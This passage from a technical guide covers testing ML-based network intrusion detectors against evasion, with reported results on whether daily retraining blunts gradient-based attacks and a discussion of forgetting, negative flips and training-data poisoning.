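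Comparing two detectors helps only a little in estimating how many attacks both missed. Suppose that during silent running the new detector finds 80 confirmed attacks and the old one finds 60, including 48 that the new one also found. The old detector therefore found 60% of the new detector's attacks. If the two work independently, it also found about 60% of all attacks, so there were about 100 in total (60 / 0.6). Together they found 92, which leaves about 8 that both missed. But if the same delay evades both detectors, their misses are not independent, and they could have missed many more than 8.

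Planted attacks give more direct evidence. Authorised testers can send altered attacks to an isolated machine on the live network and count how many the detector misses. Analysts can also review flows that scored just below the alert threshold. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar review of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly used simple methods such as cropping and blurring. Such a review cannot find attacks that the detector confidently labelled benign. Investigators can look for those by checking the stored scores of traffic from every incident discovered by other means.

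### When to test again

Test results apply to one version of the detector on one network. The defender should repeat the relevant tests whenever one of these changes:

- **Features.** A new feature may be easy for an attacker to change. The defender should check who controls it and rerun the attacks from the beginning.
- **The classifier.** Even a routine retraining needs at least a short test.
- **Traffic.** A new application or a move to another data centre can change what benign traffic looks like. The defender should first measure false alarms and recall on unaltered attacks, then check whether the attacker's limits on delay and extra packets still apply.
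- **Published attacks.** A new attack matters if it needs no more access than the attackers in the specification have. If it does, the defender should add it to the test and update the worst result for each attacker.

A change in the other controls can alter the decision even if the detector stays the same. If the security software in the example began to miss 80% of botnet infections instead of 50%, the botnet limit would fall from 10% to about 6%.

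### Whether retraining stops prepared evasions

Many defenders retrain their classifiers regularly to keep up with changing traffic, which may also disrupt an attacker who prepared against an older version. elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested this on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They retrained three classifiers daily on a random sample of all the data so far, without adding any altered traffic. The attacker had full access to the classifier on the first day and used its gradients to attack that version and the next two.

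The table gives the share of malicious flows that each classifier missed under a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. All three caught every malicious flow before the attack.

| Classifier | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 49.9% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Convolutional network | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Retraining greatly reduced evasion of the feed-forward network, but more than a tenth of the attacks still got through, and the second retraining did not help further. The support vector machine returned to exactly its original scores under all three attacks in the study. This is surprising for a linear classifier whose new training data overlapped with the old, so a defender should try to reproduce the result before relying on it.

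The accuracy figures overstate the benefit of retraining. The convolutional network's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 93.0% after one retraining, but most of its errors on the first day were false alarms on benign flows that the researchers had also altered, which a real attacker could rarely do. The experiment also covered only three days and made all its changes in feature space. The dataset contains different attacks on different days, so a daily update may have changed the classifiers more than it would on a stable network.

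Retraining should help most against attackers who depend on details of the current classifier. Attackers who spread 1,000 probes over four weeks would face 28 versions of a detector that retrains daily, and what they learned from the first might not work against the last. elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to have little effect on blind changes such as random padding, which do not use gradients. An attacker can also keep retraining, as the evader did in Wu and colleagues' tests on censorship classifiers.

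### The risks of retraining

A classifier that learns from recent traffic can forget older attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy reduced this risk by including data from earlier days in each training sample. They also warn of negative flips, in which an updated classifier misclassifies inputs that the old version got right. Overall recall can hide negative flips. If the new version catches 40 attacks that the old one missed and misses 40 that the old one caught, recall stays the same, but an attacker using one of the newly missed attacks now gets through. The defender should therefore compare the two versions flow by flow.

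Retraining also gives attackers a chance to poison the data. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors for industrial control systems that retrain on data from normal operation. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during training, so that the detector later accepts a real attack. A network detector faces a similar risk if it treats all traffic that raised no alert as benign training data. It would then learn to classify the delayed password-guessing flows that evaded it as harmless.

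Some filters drop a training sample if adding it lowers the classifier's accuracy. These filters may miss poisoned samples whose effect is small or confined to one type of attack. A defender can also hold out a set of attacks with verified labels from training, test every new version of the classifier on it, and keep the previous version in case the new one does worse.
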